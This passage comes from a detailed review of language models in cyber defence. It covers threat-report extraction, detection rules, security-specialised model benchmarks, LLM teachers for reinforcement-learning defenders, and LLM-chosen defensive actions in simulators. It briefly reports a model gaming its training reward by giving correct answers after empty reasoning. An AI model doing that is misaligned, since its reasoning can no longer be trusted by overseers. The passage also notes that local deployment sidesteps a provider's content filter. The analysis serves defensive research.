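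Hakim and Song tested the fixed checks in step 3 by extracting relations once with each of seven models and comparing the results with and without the checks. The checks lowered F1 slightly for all seven because they also removed correct relations. Precision rose by up to 0.013 for the four models on providers' servers and fell by 0.010 to 0.030 for the three on the researchers' own computer. The checks had been written around the output of strong models, and the local models labelled entity types more loosely, so the checks removed many facts that were correct but badly labelled. With Qwen2.5-7B, the checks lowered precision when the model ran locally and raised it when the model ran on the provider's server. An organisation that changes the model in such a pipeline has to test the checks again.

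### Writing and checking a detection rule

A detection rule is a condition that monitoring software tests against telemetry. Sigma is an open format for such rules, and conversion tools translate it into queries for particular monitoring products. A rule for the Grey Heron attack might have these parts:

- **Data:** new processes on Windows servers
- **Condition:** the FileGate service has started a command shell
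- **Exception:** FileGate's own nightly maintenance script
- **Source:** CVE-A, T1190 and the first sentence of the report

A simpler rule would flag any connection to 203.0.113.25. A model is more likely to get this rule right, since it needs only an indicator, but the rule becomes useless as soon as Grey Heron changes servers. The command-shell rule keeps working for longer because it describes what the attack does.

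LLMCloudHunter, a system from 2024, drafts Sigma rules from published reports on attacks against cloud services. One of its tests was whether the drafts converted into working queries. This catches malformed rules, but a rule can convert perfectly and still look for the wrong thing. The mistaken SQL-injection rule from the CVE-B error shows how much different checks can catch:

| Check | Result for the mistaken rule |
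|---|---|
| Convert it into a query | Passes, because its syntax is correct |
| Compare it with the knowledge graph | Passes, because the graph contains the same error |
| Compare it with the original report | Fails, if the reviewer notices that CVE-B belongs to Ash Finch |
| Replay Grey Heron's attack on test machines | Fails, because it never fires |
| Run it on a month of ordinary telemetry | Passes with few or no alerts, which can look like a sign of quality |

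The last check matters for correct rules too. Without its exception, the command-shell rule would raise one false alarm per server every night, or 1,200 a month across 40 servers. That is enough for analysts to start ignoring the rule before Grey Heron attacks.

### Weights, documents or explicit facts

A defence system can keep what it learns from threat reports in three places. Security pretraining or fine-tuning puts it in a model's weights. Retrieval keeps it in documents, and when a question arrives, a program looks them up and adds them to the model's input. Graphs and rules store it as explicit facts that ordinary code can read.

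| | Model weights | Retrieved documents | Graph or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | Train again, then retest the whole model | Add, replace or delete a document | Edit one link or rule, and everything derived from it |
| Tracing a fact to its source | Not possible from the weights alone | Follow the link to the document, if the model really used it | Read the source stored with the link, if the pipeline kept it |
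| When a fact is stale | The model repeats it fluently, with no date | The old document may come up alongside its correction, or instead of it | Every program that reads the graph keeps acting on it until somebody removes it |

Foundation-Sec-8B is a prominent example of a model that stores security knowledge in its weights. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the network company Cisco made it by training Meta's general model Llama-3.1-8B further on 8 billion tokens of security text. The 2026 reasoning version writes out its steps before it answers. To build it, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about two million worked examples, roughly a quarter of them about security. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generated five answers to each question and a program rewarded the correct ones.

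This kind of training seems to teach general patterns better than individual facts. Mezzi and colleagues asked their three general models which vulnerabilities particular hacking groups had exploited, without giving them any reports. All the campaigns dated from 2020 or earlier, so the information could have been in the training data, but recall was between 0.06 and 0.17. After fine-tuning, Mistral Large 2 produced no correct vulnerabilities.

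A reasoning model's written steps do not solve the tracing problem, because the model generates them in the same way as the answer. In an early version of Foundation-Sec's reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on the final answer, and the model learned to give correct answers after empty or meaningless reasoning. Yang and colleagues fixed this by penalising reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive, but the penalty does not test whether the reasoning led to the answer.

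Retrieval gives a reader evidence to check, but the evidence a model quotes may not closely match its source. Qian found that, for the three models, 24% to 40% of the quoted evidence closely matched the text the model had worked from. One reason was that the models gave standard names such as "Spearphishing Link" where the report had a phrase like "malicious hyperlink in the email attachment". Retrieval and step-by-step prompting improved the extraction of groups by up to 0.13 in F1 but made almost no difference for vulnerabilities. This is consistent with confusion about context being the main error, since extra documents also mention more groups and vulnerabilities.

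Models also do not reliably follow corrections. When Qian added a sentence withdrawing the true vulnerability from a report, DeepSeek-V4-Flash dropped it in 34% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 76%. Deleting or replacing the old document is therefore safer than adding a correction to the collection.

Explicit facts are the easiest to correct, provided the pipeline has kept their sources. If investigators later find that Ash Finch, not Grey Heron, carried out the hospital attacks, an analyst can move one link. The detection rule, the list of Grey Heron's methods and any merged entries must change too, and a program can find them only if each is stored with the link it came from. CTIForge stores the paragraph, the supporting sentence and the outcome of the checks with every link, but this does not guarantee that the facts are right. Its checks flagged 75 entity types as wrong, but about 600 disagreed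 with the reference answers.

The three approaches can work together. The Microsoft system in Chen and colleagues' study uses a language model to find related articles and draft a report, checks technical details against outside databases such as VirusTotal, and passes the draft to an analyst. Facts that change, such as addresses and aliases, belong in the documents and databases, where somebody can correct them in minutes. The model's weights are better suited to skills that change slowly, such as recognising the kind of programming mistake a vulnerability description refers to.

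### Are security-specialised models better?

In January 2026, Yang and colleagues compared the reasoning version of Foundation-Sec-8B with general models. The scores below are percentages, and the one for technique extraction is an F1 that gives partial credit. Most of the recent vulnerabilities date from 2025.

| Model | Multiple choice | Weakness, CTIBench | Weakness, recent vulnerabilities | Technique extraction | Multi-step questions |
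|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7 | 53.1 | 47.3 | 13.2 | 33.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 64.9 | 54.2 | 46.4 | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | 69.1 | 75.3 | 70.4 | 49.1 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.2 | 68.4 | 60.7 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5 | 81.9 | 72.8 | 70.1 | 57.8 | 64.3 |

Security training clearly improved Foundation-Sec-8B over its base model and raised its score on weaknesses to GPT-5's level. Its result on recent vulnerabilities makes it unlikely that the model had simply memorised the test. GPT-5 kept a large lead on techniques and multi-step questions. Foundation-Sec scored higher than Qwen-3-8B, a general model of the same size, on all five tests in the table, but Qwen scored higher on all four tests of broad security knowledge, for example 83.5% against 72.5% on SecBench.

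In an outside comparison from September 2026, Berriche and colleagues tested every model under the same procedure. The last four models in the table specialise in security, and the others are general. The first two scores come from CTIBench and the other three from AthenaBench.

| Model | Multiple choice | Weakness | Technique | Attribution | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1 | 75.4 | 79.2 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
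| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 74.2 | 66.4 | 30.0 | 41.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 74.4 | 70.9 | 49.4 | 22.0 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 73.0 | 71.8 | 49.6 | 16.0 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.6 | 63.1 | 29.4 | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.3 | 65.9 | 26.8 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Primus-Nemotron-70B | 69.2 | 65.3 | 53.2 | 19.0 | 14.9 |
| RedSage-Qwen3-8B | 65.2 | 75.7 | 51.0 | 19.0 | 23.7 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 56.4 | 69.4 | 38.0 | 21.0 | 24.8 |
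| Primus-Merged-8B | 45.0 | 67.5 | 33.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Specialised models do better than general models of the same size. Primus-Nemotron-70B beat Llama-3.3-70B on all five tasks, though only the gap on techniques is large. RedSage, with 8 billion parameters, roughly matched general models four times its size on techniques and mitigations. It also matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on weaknesses, where its 0.3-point lead is well within the standard error of about 1.4 points for each score on 1,000 questions. All four specialised models trailed Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 on multiple choice, and none came close to the two largest general models on techniques, attribution or mitigations. That gap has probably grown with the release of newer general models.

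The Foundation-Sec model in this test, apparently the reasoning version, scored 69.4% on weaknesses and 56.4% on multiple-choice questions, below the 75.3% and 69.1% that Yang and colleagues reported. Ranking models with a benchmark's own code can also make specialised ones look better than they are. On a set of 100 computer-security questions, all four specialised models fell three to seven places when Berriche and colleagues switched to the common procedure.

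These benchmarks mostly use short questions, so they do not show whether security training helps a model tell an incident from its background in a long report. The limited evidence from longer tasks is discouraging. Fine-tuning lowered most of the extraction scores in the 2025 study and did not help Microsoft's models identify techniques. Trendyol-70B also did worse than Llama-3.3-70B on Doppalapudi and colleagues' largest simulated network.

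A small specialised model still makes sense for an organisation that cannot send its data to an outside provider, particularly for classifying vulnerabilities. Running a model locally also avoids a provider's content filter. When Qian used a hosted model, the filter blocked the reports on 15 campaigns because they described attacks.

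## Can a language model help train a reinforcement-learning defender?

A reinforcement-learning defender starts with none of the security knowledge that the benchmarks in the previous section measure. Its parameters are random, so in its first simulated intrusions it is about as likely to disrupt a healthy server as to repair a compromised one. In CAGE 2 it chooses among 145 actions at each step, and the reward is a single number for the whole network, so it cannot tell from the reward which action helped. In the 15-host Cyberwheel experiment described earlier, ordinary PPO needed more than two million steps to beat a simple rule. Bad early decisions only waste computing time in a simulator, but on a live network they would cause outages.

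A language model could shorten this phase by acting as a teacher, which developers remove before the defender is deployed because it is slow and uses a lot of memory. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) used a model with 8 billion parameters that took 3.69 seconds to answer and 16 GiB of memory to load, while the policy it taught responds in milliseconds. Researchers have tried putting the teacher's advice into the reward function, the choice of actions, and a small bonus added to the existing reward.

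### Reward shaping and its guarantee

Changing the reward can change which policy is best. Suppose a designer adds 1 point each time the defender restores a compromised workstation. The defender can then collect points by letting the intruder back in and restoring the workstation again.

Potential-based shaping removes this loophole. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which rates how good each state is, and adds the following bonus to the reward when the network moves from state *s* to state *s′*:

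*F*(*s*, *s′*) = *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Let Φ be 0 when the workstation is clean and −1 when it is compromised, with *γ* at 0.99. An infection then adds 0.99 × (−1) − 0 = −0.99. Restoring the workstation adds 0 − (−1) = 1, which is worth 0.99 because it comes a step later. The two cancel, so the loop earns nothing. Over a whole episode of *T* steps, all the intermediate terms cancel in the same way:

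*F*₀ + *γF*₁ + … + *γ*ᵀ⁻¹*F*ₜ₋₁ = *γ*ᵀΦ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s*₀), where *s*ₜ is the final state

The starting state does not depend on the policy, so if the final term is zero, shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out the conditions. In episodes that end, as in CAGE, the designer can meet them by setting Φ to zero at the end. Most of the theory also assumes that Φ depends on the true state, which a network defender cannot see.

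The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly the defender finds it. It is also hard to apply to a teacher's advice, which usually recommends an action, while Φ rates network states. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method for converting arbitrary advice into potential form, but later work found that this method could still change the best policy. One remedy is to shrink the bonus to zero by the end of training.

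### A language model writes the reward table

In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), the language model sets the rewards directly. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a description of the Cyberwheel simulator, along with its existing reward tables, and asked how to make the defender more "proactive". The defender protects 15 hosts and can place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. After the model's first answer, the researchers asked for a version in which decoys still carried a penalty.

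| Action | Existing table | Proactive 1 | Proactive 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −5, and −1 per step | −5, and −1 per step |
| Place a decoy | −20 | +20, and +2 per step | −5, and −0.5 per step |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10, and −2 per step | −10 |

Proactive 1 shows how easily such a table can go wrong. A decoy placed at the start of a 100-step episode earns the defender about 220 points whether or not anyone attacks, while the existing table deducts 50 points when the attacker achieves its goal on a real host.

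The model also rewrote the points for the attacker's steps, which count against the defender on real hosts and in its favour on decoys. An "aggressive" version raised these points, and a "stealthy" version lowered the immediate points but added large recurring ones. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a defender on each of the nine combinations. Reward totals on different scales cannot be compared, so they measured how long the attacker took to do damage. The table gives how many steps passed before the first damage in at least 95% of 50 test episodes.

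| Points for the attacker's steps | Existing defender table | Proactive 1 | Proactive 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The experiment does not support Mukherjee and colleagues' conclusion that a defender should switch policies according to the kind of attacker it meets, because the attacker followed the same script throughout and only the points for its steps changed. The table compares nine reward designs against one attacker. The best design, with both parts written by the model, delayed damage three steps longer than the simulator's own design. This difference is weak evidence because each figure depends on the worst two or three episodes out of 50 and the researchers report no repeated training runs.

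Bahrpeyma distinguishes adding to a task reward from replacing it, and shaping theory's guarantee covers only additions, so it doesn't apply here. The trained defender therefore has to be judged by a measure independent of its training reward, as it was in this experiment. A natural next step is to show the language model the outcome and let it revise the reward table. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes such a loop for tasks outside security, in which a program trains a policy on the model's reward, gives the model the policy's success rate and other diagnostics, and asks for a new version.

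### Advice that guides the choice of actions

Before using a language model, Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah compared four ways for a teacher to pass advice to a reinforcement-learning defender in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025). The teacher was a small policy trained for 100 episodes. The group uses a modified CAGE 2 in which good defenders score around 60 to 70, so its scores can't be compared with official ones.

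| Method | How the advice enters training | Result over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward bonus | 2.5 extra points for the advised action, 1 for another action on the same host | No noticeable gain |
| Extra input | The advice becomes part of the observation | No noticeable gain |
| Action masking | The program suppresses all other actions, then gradually allows them | Starts at about 50, dips to about 40 as the mask fades |
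| Auxiliary loss | Training penalises the policy for giving the advised action a low probability | Matches the teacher by episode 20, against 110 without advice |

They then combined the last two methods and replaced the small policy with Cyber-Risk-Llama-8B, a language model trained on security text. It had scored highest of four such models, with 45.5 points out of 100, on a test whose questions came from a script and whose correct answers the researchers chose by hand. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, the defender's training minimises

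*L* = *σL*_PPO − (1 − *σ*) log *π*(*a*_teacher | *s*)

where *L*_PPO is the ordinary training loss and *a*_teacher is the advised action. The weight *σ* rises to 1 as the teacher's influence fades. By episode 64, the defender was learning only from the simulator.

Tholl and colleagues found that the guided defender started at an average reward of about 55, compared with 25 for an unguided one, and reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner, but the two ended up about equal. Advice in the form of single actions made the policy far too certain. It gave its top action a probability of 99.96%, while a defender trained alone for 10,000 episodes gave its top action 55%. At 99.96%, a defender tries something else only about once in 78 episodes of 32 steps each, so it has little chance to discover improvements. Using the language model's probabilities for every action and host, instead of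 its single answer, raised the average reward from about 59 to 68 just after the guidance ended.

The model's performance depended heavily on the prompt. It put hosts labelled "enterprise" ahead of the more important operational server, despite contrary instructions in the prompt, so the researchers replaced the names with generic ones such as "host1" and "action1". Tholl's master's thesis (2025), also titled *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, reports one case in which an extra line break turned an unusable answer into a usable one. Performance improved most when the prompt gave step-by-step rules, such as never restoring a host without suspicious files or processes. The researchers did not compare the model with a short program that applies the same rules, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model's own knowledge.

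In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2026), the teacher scored about 70 with the better prompt, but the defender got worse once it began learning alone. By about episode 1,200 it was no better than an unguided one. The researchers therefore stopped training after 240 episodes of copying the teacher, which produced a 64,910-parameter policy that matched the 8-billion-parameter model. An unguided defender trained for 50,000 episodes sometimes overtook it but did not stay ahead.

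The researchers also tried seven ways to let the copy improve beyond its teacher, and none did so consistently. They suggest that the simulator's reward may favour a different policy from the teacher's, but this is hard to reconcile with the teacher's higher score on that reward. The learning algorithm seems more likely to be at fault. While the defender copies the teacher, the part of it that estimates future reward trains almost only on situations the teacher's choices lead to, and the thesis found that this part's errors grew when the guidance ended. However, several of the seven attempts targeted that part and did not prevent the decline.

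The group repeated the copying on nine networks of 4 to 12 hosts, training a new copy for each. Unguided training overtook the copy on the 7-host network after about 700 episodes and matched it on four others by about episode 1,250. These tests show that the procedure works on several networks, but not that a copy trained for one network can defend another.

### Ask the Expert

Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, consult the language model only occasionally and keep the simulator's reward. Their defender learns with PPO and always chooses its own actions. Training works as follows:

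1. At each step, code reads a breakdown of the reward and sorts the hosts into compromised, newly compromised and clean.
2. If any host is newly compromised, the program saves the situation, the defender's action and the change in reward. It keeps the latest 200 such hard states.
3. After 20 rollouts (batches of 2,048 steps), and every ten rollouts from then on, the program sends the language model up to 20 recent hard states. It favours those with the steepest falls in reward and includes at most three per host. The prompt also contains the model's past suggestions and their outcomes.
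4. The model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, names an action for each host. It can choose to analyse the host, remove malicious processes or restore the host. In CAGE 1, it can also set up a decoy. The program discards invalid answers.
5. The program converts the advice into a weight *w* for each action on that host. The advised action gets 1.0. Restore gets 0.5, remove 0.3 and analyse 0.15 when they are not the advised action.
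6. At the end of each rollout, the program adds a bonus wherever the defender chose one of these actions on a newly compromised host. PPO then learns from the adjusted rewards.

Advice expires after a fixed number of rollouts. The bonus formula is

*r̃*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *β w*(*a*ₜ), with *β* = 0.01

If the model advises removing malicious processes from a host and the defender restores the host instead, the bonus is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. CAGE 1 and 2 deduct 1 point for each restore.

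Martinez and colleagues compared the method with plain PPO and with potential-based shaping, whose potential Φ was a threat score computed from the defender's observations. The table gives the best of the three shaping strengths they tried. Each test used 20 episodes of 100 steps.

| Task and attacker | Ask the Expert, early | PPO, early | Ask the Expert, final | PPO, final | Potential-based, final |
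|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −59.6 | −80.5 | −22.3 | −25.9 | −34.4 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −27.9 | −36.8 | −9.7 | −27.7 | −18.0 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −61.3 | −89.7 | −17.9 | −21.5 | −24.7 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −98.8 | −139.9 | −28.6 | −30.4 | −34.2 |

"Early" means after 75,000 steps in the first row and 100,000 in the others, and "final" means after 300,000. Ask the Expert has the best score in every column it appears in, but it leads PPO by less than 4 points in three of the four final comparisons. The researchers do not report the number of training runs.

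The bonus is at most 0.01 per step, or 1 point over 100 steps. In practice it adds much less, because hosts are not newly compromised at every step. The final leads over PPO range from 1.8 to 18 points, which is too large for the bonus to account for directly, so if the leads are real, they must come from a better policy.

The small bonus also limits what the method loses by giving up the potential-based guarantee. Let *B*(*π*) be the total bonus that policy *π* collects, which lies between 0 and 1. If *π′* is the best policy with the bonus and *π*\* the best without it, then

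*J*(*π′*) + *B*(*π′*) ≥ *J*(*π*\*) + *B*(*π*\*), so *J*(*π′*) ≥ *J*(*π*\*) − 1

The bonus can therefore change which policy is best, but the new policy's original return is at most 1 point lower. The defender also gains nothing overall by letting a host be reinfected to collect another bonus, since it loses at least 0.1 points for each step that an intruder has administrator access. Both calculations assume that the bonus and the reward are on the same scale. Martinez and colleagues normalise data during training but do not say whether this includes rewards. If it does, the bonus could be worth considerably more in the original points.

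It is hard to see how such a small bonus could improve learning so much. The schedule allows at most 13 queries in 300,000 steps, with the first after about 41,000. Until then, the agent receives only default bonuses of at most 0.001. But after 50,000 steps in CAGE 1, at most four rollouts after the first advice arrived, Ask the Expert led PPO by 36 points against B-line (−86.7 versus −122.9). Chance differences between training runs could explain part of that lead.

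Nor do the experiments separate the model's advice from the rules around it, which favour restoring in every case:

| Newly compromised host | Weight for restoring it |
|---|---|
| No current advice | 0.1 |
| The model advises another action | 0.5 |
| The model advises restoring | 1.0 |
| The latest answer does not mention the host | 1.0 |

A program with no language model could give most of these bonuses by always rewarding a restore. Martinez and colleagues did not test such a program, random advice, or the default weights alone. They also adapted the prompt to each attacker's known behaviour, which gave their method information that PPO and the potential-based version lacked. The results show that the full method learned faster than the alternatives tested, but not that the language model's advice was the reason.

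### What is gained and lost by removing the teacher

The language model can be removed after training, leaving a small, fast policy that needs no outside provider. According to the thesis, such a policy takes 128 KiB of memory, against 16 GiB for the language model. Attackers also can't manipulate a language model that is no longer there, although they can still influence the telemetry the policy depends on. The language model's speed hardly matters during training, so developers could use the strongest one available, but the two experiments in which the model gave advice used a small or low-cost one.

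The defender's knowledge stops growing when training ends. If somebody publishes a new vulnerability the next day, the policy cannot read the report, and its fixed observation has no place for the information. Retraining with Ask the Expert would need only about a dozen new queries, but somebody would have to build a simulator that includes the new attack. The language model's advice is also limited, because it can recommend restoring a host but cannot pass on the reason.

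Tholl and colleagues also warn that the copied policy may inherit its teacher's hallucinations and poor decisions, and they did not test either the teacher or the copy against deliberate attacks. A person can read a language model's stated reason for an action, though that reason may not be the real cause. The copy outputs only probabilities, so an inherited mistake is harder to notice before it affects the network.

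## Can a language model choose the defensive actions itself?

Martinez and colleagues use a language model only during training because they consider such models too slow and too hard to trust for live decisions. Other researchers have let a language model choose the actions and compared it with trained policies. Two of these comparisons gave opposite results. In one, a team of trained policies lost about a fifth as many points as a team of language models. In the other, a language model with no training on the task held an intruder back far better than policies trained for each network.

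### GPT-4o-mini against a trained team

Castro and colleagues tested two teams of five defenders in CAGE 4. In one team, every defender was a copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which received each observation through the text wrapper described earlier and answered with an action. The other team used KEEP's graph policy, which the researchers trained and adapted to their eight-bit messages. Both teams faced attackers that scanned aggressively, scanned stealthily, or focused on disrupting operations or degrading services.

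The trained team averaged −493 (standard deviation 96), and the GPT-4o-mini team averaged −2,547 (standard deviation 499). An experiment took 45.2 seconds with the trained policies and 4,704.6 seconds with the language models, about 104 times as long.

Against the attacker that concentrated on disrupting operations, the GPT-4o-mini team did worse than a team that took no action. Castro and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which ignores how much of the network the attacker controls, but that does not explain why defending was worse than doing nothing. Either the language models' actions harmed users, for example by blocking traffic, or the team was unlucky in a small sample.

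### A planner and an executor

Hierarchical control splits decision-making into levels that work at different speeds. Doppalapudi and colleagues used a planner and an executor. Every five steps, the planner picks one subnet to defend. The executor acts inside that subnet at every step and can place a decoy, isolate a host or do nothing.

Suppose a network has 1,010 hosts in ten equal subnets. Without the split, a defender chooses among 1,021 options at every step: isolate any of the 1,010 hosts, place a decoy in any of the ten subnets, or do nothing. With the split, the planner has ten options and the executor has 103.

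The researchers compared three configurations on Cyberwheel networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts:

- **RL+RL:** PPO trains both levels, and trains them again for each network size.
- **LLM+RL:** a frozen language model plans, and the trained executor acts.
- **LLM+LLM:** a frozen language model does both jobs.

The scripted attacker starts on a random host, scans the network, moves to other machines, gains higher privileges and takes down a server. The compromise rate is the share of steps in which the attacker successfully moves to another machine, and the impact rate is the share in which it disrupts its target. The table gives both as percentages, with compromise first.

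| Planner and executor | 15 hosts | 100 hosts | 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policies for both | 5.32 / 1.22 | 14.88 / 5.10 | 17.95 / 15.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B and trained executor | 7.15 / 16.45 | 11.95 / 3.20 | 11.75 / 9.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B for both | 1.15 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B for both | 2.10 / 0.60 | 2.25 / 0.25 | 1.15 / 0.10 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B for both | 6.35 / 0.15 | 10.20 / 3.20 | 1.85 / 0.85 |
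| Qwen3-8B for both | 7.10 / 3.80 | 6.95 / 3.90 | 4.60 / 2.95 |
| Trendyol-70B for both | 1.30 / 0.05 | 8.70 / 2.80 | 14.45 / 11.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B for both | 10.60 / 4.45 | 17.85 / 5.75 | 17.00 / 14.10 |

Each language-model test covers 20 episodes of 100 steps, so a compromise rate of 1.00% means the attacker makes 20 successful moves in 2,000 steps, an average of one per episode. A rate of 17.95% means about 18 per episode.

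Using a language model only as the planner helped much less, and on the small network it made the defence worse. With Llama-3.3-70B as planner there, the attacker disrupted its target in 16.45% of steps, compared with 1.22% when both the planner and the executor were trained. The executor had been trained alongside a different planner, so it may work poorly with the language model's choices.

Doppalapudi and colleagues conclude that good execution matters more than good planning. Their results fit that view, but they did not test the fourth configuration, a trained planner with a language model as executor, so it is unclear whether the language model's planning contributed anything.

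### Why the results might differ

| | Castro and colleagues | Doppalapudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | GPT-4o-mini for the full team | Six open models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters |
| Defenders | Five, each observing its own zones | One, covering the whole network |
| Actions offered to the model | Analyse, place a decoy, remove, restore, block or allow traffic | Isolate, place a decoy, do nothing |
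| What the result measures | Mostly harm to users' work | The attacker's progress |
| Trained opponent | KEEP, retrained | A two-level PPO defender |
| Test | Two episodes of 500 steps per setting | 20 episodes of 100 steps, one seed |

GPT-4o-mini's limited capability is unlikely to be the whole reason for its defeat in CAGE 4. It is a weak model by current standards, and capability clearly matters in Cyberwheel, where the 3-billion-parameter model did no better than the trained policies. But even a weak model can win there. Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, beat the trained policies on both larger networks.

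The actions and the measure probably matter more. In Cyberwheel, isolating a host removes it from normal network connections, and neither reported rate includes the disruption to the person using it. CAGE 4 has no such action. Restoring a machine there takes five steps and loses the defender a point. Blocking traffic between zones can stop users from working, and the score mostly measures whether they can work. A defender that reacts strongly to every alert could therefore do well in Cyberwheel and badly in CAGE 4.

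Castro and colleagues deliberately left the reward out of the prompt because a real defender would not have one. GPT-4o-mini therefore had no way to take into account that the penalty for a user's failed work is ten times as large in an active mission zone, while the trained team had learned such things throughout its training.

The Cyberwheel comparison instead favours the language model. PPO learned from a reward that deducts points for isolating hosts and for needless disruption, but the comparison uses only measures of the attacker's progress. A policy that learned to hold back would look worse on those measures, while a language model tries to stop an attacker without special instruction. Each comparison therefore measured something that favoured its winner. Orange's code release, *Supplemental material to the paper From Zero-Shot to Reward-Aware*, supports a more direct test because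 it compares prompting strategies with a PPO baseline in another version of CybORG.

The prompt also omitted two actions, Monitor and Sleep. Leaving out Monitor did no harm, because CAGE 4 runs it automatically at every step. Without Sleep, a busy defender had to choose another action, which the simulator discarded.

In the supervision experiment by Rice and colleagues, waiting until a defender was idle saved 25 to 28 points per episode against the standard attacker. Against the harsher Wrecker, it saved 173 points for KEEP and 316 for H-MARL Expert. Even 316 points is less than a sixth of the 2,054-point gap between Castro's two teams.

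A team that orders many Restores could lose more points, since each order carries a one-point penalty even if the simulator discards it. Five defenders ordering one at every step would lose 2,500 points per episode. Castro and colleagues found that o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model than GPT-4o-mini, avoided Restore, but they did not publish how often the GPT-4o-mini team chose it.

Castro and colleagues tested three prompts on a team with one language model and four simple default defenders. GPT-4o-mini scored −2,888 with plain instructions, −3,219 with worked examples added, and −3,810 with the role of a cybersecurity expert. They then used the role and the examples for every model, although GPT-4o-mini had done best without either.

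The wording of a prompt can change a result substantially. A better prompt raised the average reward of Tholl and colleagues' language-model teacher by about 35%.

Castro's trained team was not especially strong. It averaged −493, while the released version of KEEP scores about −191 against the standard attacker. The harder attackers could account for some of the shortfall, but Castro and colleagues say the choice of attacker made little difference to the trained team. A better-trained team would have beaten GPT-4o-mini by more, so this weakness does not help to explain GPT-4o-mini's defeat.

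In Cyberwheel, the language model may have won partly because the trained defender it was compared with was weak. The trained defender got worse as the network grew, even though the researchers retrained it for each size, so it may have needed more training on the larger networks. They do not report how long they trained it, and ordinary PPO learned very slowly in the 15-host Cyberwheel experiment described earlier.

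They also did not test a simple rule, such as isolating any host above a chosen attack stage. A short program could do this because the observation includes each host's estimated stage. If such a rule also kept compromise near 1%, Llama-3.3-70B's result would mainly show that the task is easy for any defender willing to isolate hosts.

### How much weight the two results can bear

Castro and colleagues ran two episodes per setting. That is enough to show which team did better, because the gap between the teams is more than four times the larger standard deviation. It is too few to rank the language models or to tell which attacker they do best against. The prompt comparison also has too few episodes, so its differences of a few hundred points may be noise.

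Doppalapudi and colleagues used a single random seed for all their evaluations. The difference between 20 successful moves and 359 is far too large to come from chance within an episode, but one seed is not enough to measure how much the trained baseline's score would vary with retraining, as KEEP's did. Small differences in the table mean little, such as the three moves separating Llama-3.3-70B (1.00%) from Qwen3-32B (1.15%) on the large network.

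Over 2,000 steps, one event changes a rate by 0.05 percentage points, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.05%. All the language-model results are, but several results for the baseline, the fully trained defender, are not, including 5.32% and 14.88%. These may come from a different number of episodes or an average over several runs, so the comparison may be less closely matched than the shared seed suggests.

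A more serious gap is that the researchers don't report how many healthy machines the language model isolated. The simulator's reward deducts 10 points for isolating an uncompromised host, but they don't report the total reward either. On the 15-host network, a defender could isolate every machine in 15 steps and leave the attacker almost nothing to do for the remaining 85. The compromise rate would be excellent, but the network would be unusable.

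Winning this way is harder on the large network because the defender, with one action per step, can isolate at most 100 of the 1,010 hosts in an episode. It has to use the alerts to find roughly where the attacker is, and it could still isolate dozens of healthy hosts in the process.

In the planning test on the large network, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, each paired with the trained executor, all scored exactly 11.75% for compromise, 9.25% for impact and 25.00% for the share of steps in which the attacker's action failed or hit a decoy. Other planners scored differently with the same executor, so the planner's choices do affect the outcome. The most likely explanation is that the three models picked the same subnets in all or nearly all of their 400 decisions. If so, this test cannot show whether a larger model plans better, and a simple rule such as "choose the subnet with the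 most alerts" might have done as well.

### Stronger models running real commands

Three experiments from 2026 ran on real software in test networks instead of simulating the actions. None compared the language model with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, gave a language model a narrow job. After a sensor raises an alert, the model queries the telemetry and decides whether to block a network address. One version looks for the attacker's control server, and the other looks for data leaving the network. The attack imitated DarkSide, the ransomware group behind the 2021 Colonial Pipeline incident. Each model had six trials:

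| Model | Attacks contained | Reason for the failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 6 | |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 of 6 | Final answer lacked the required report |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 6 | Report missing in three trials; attack not confirmed in one |

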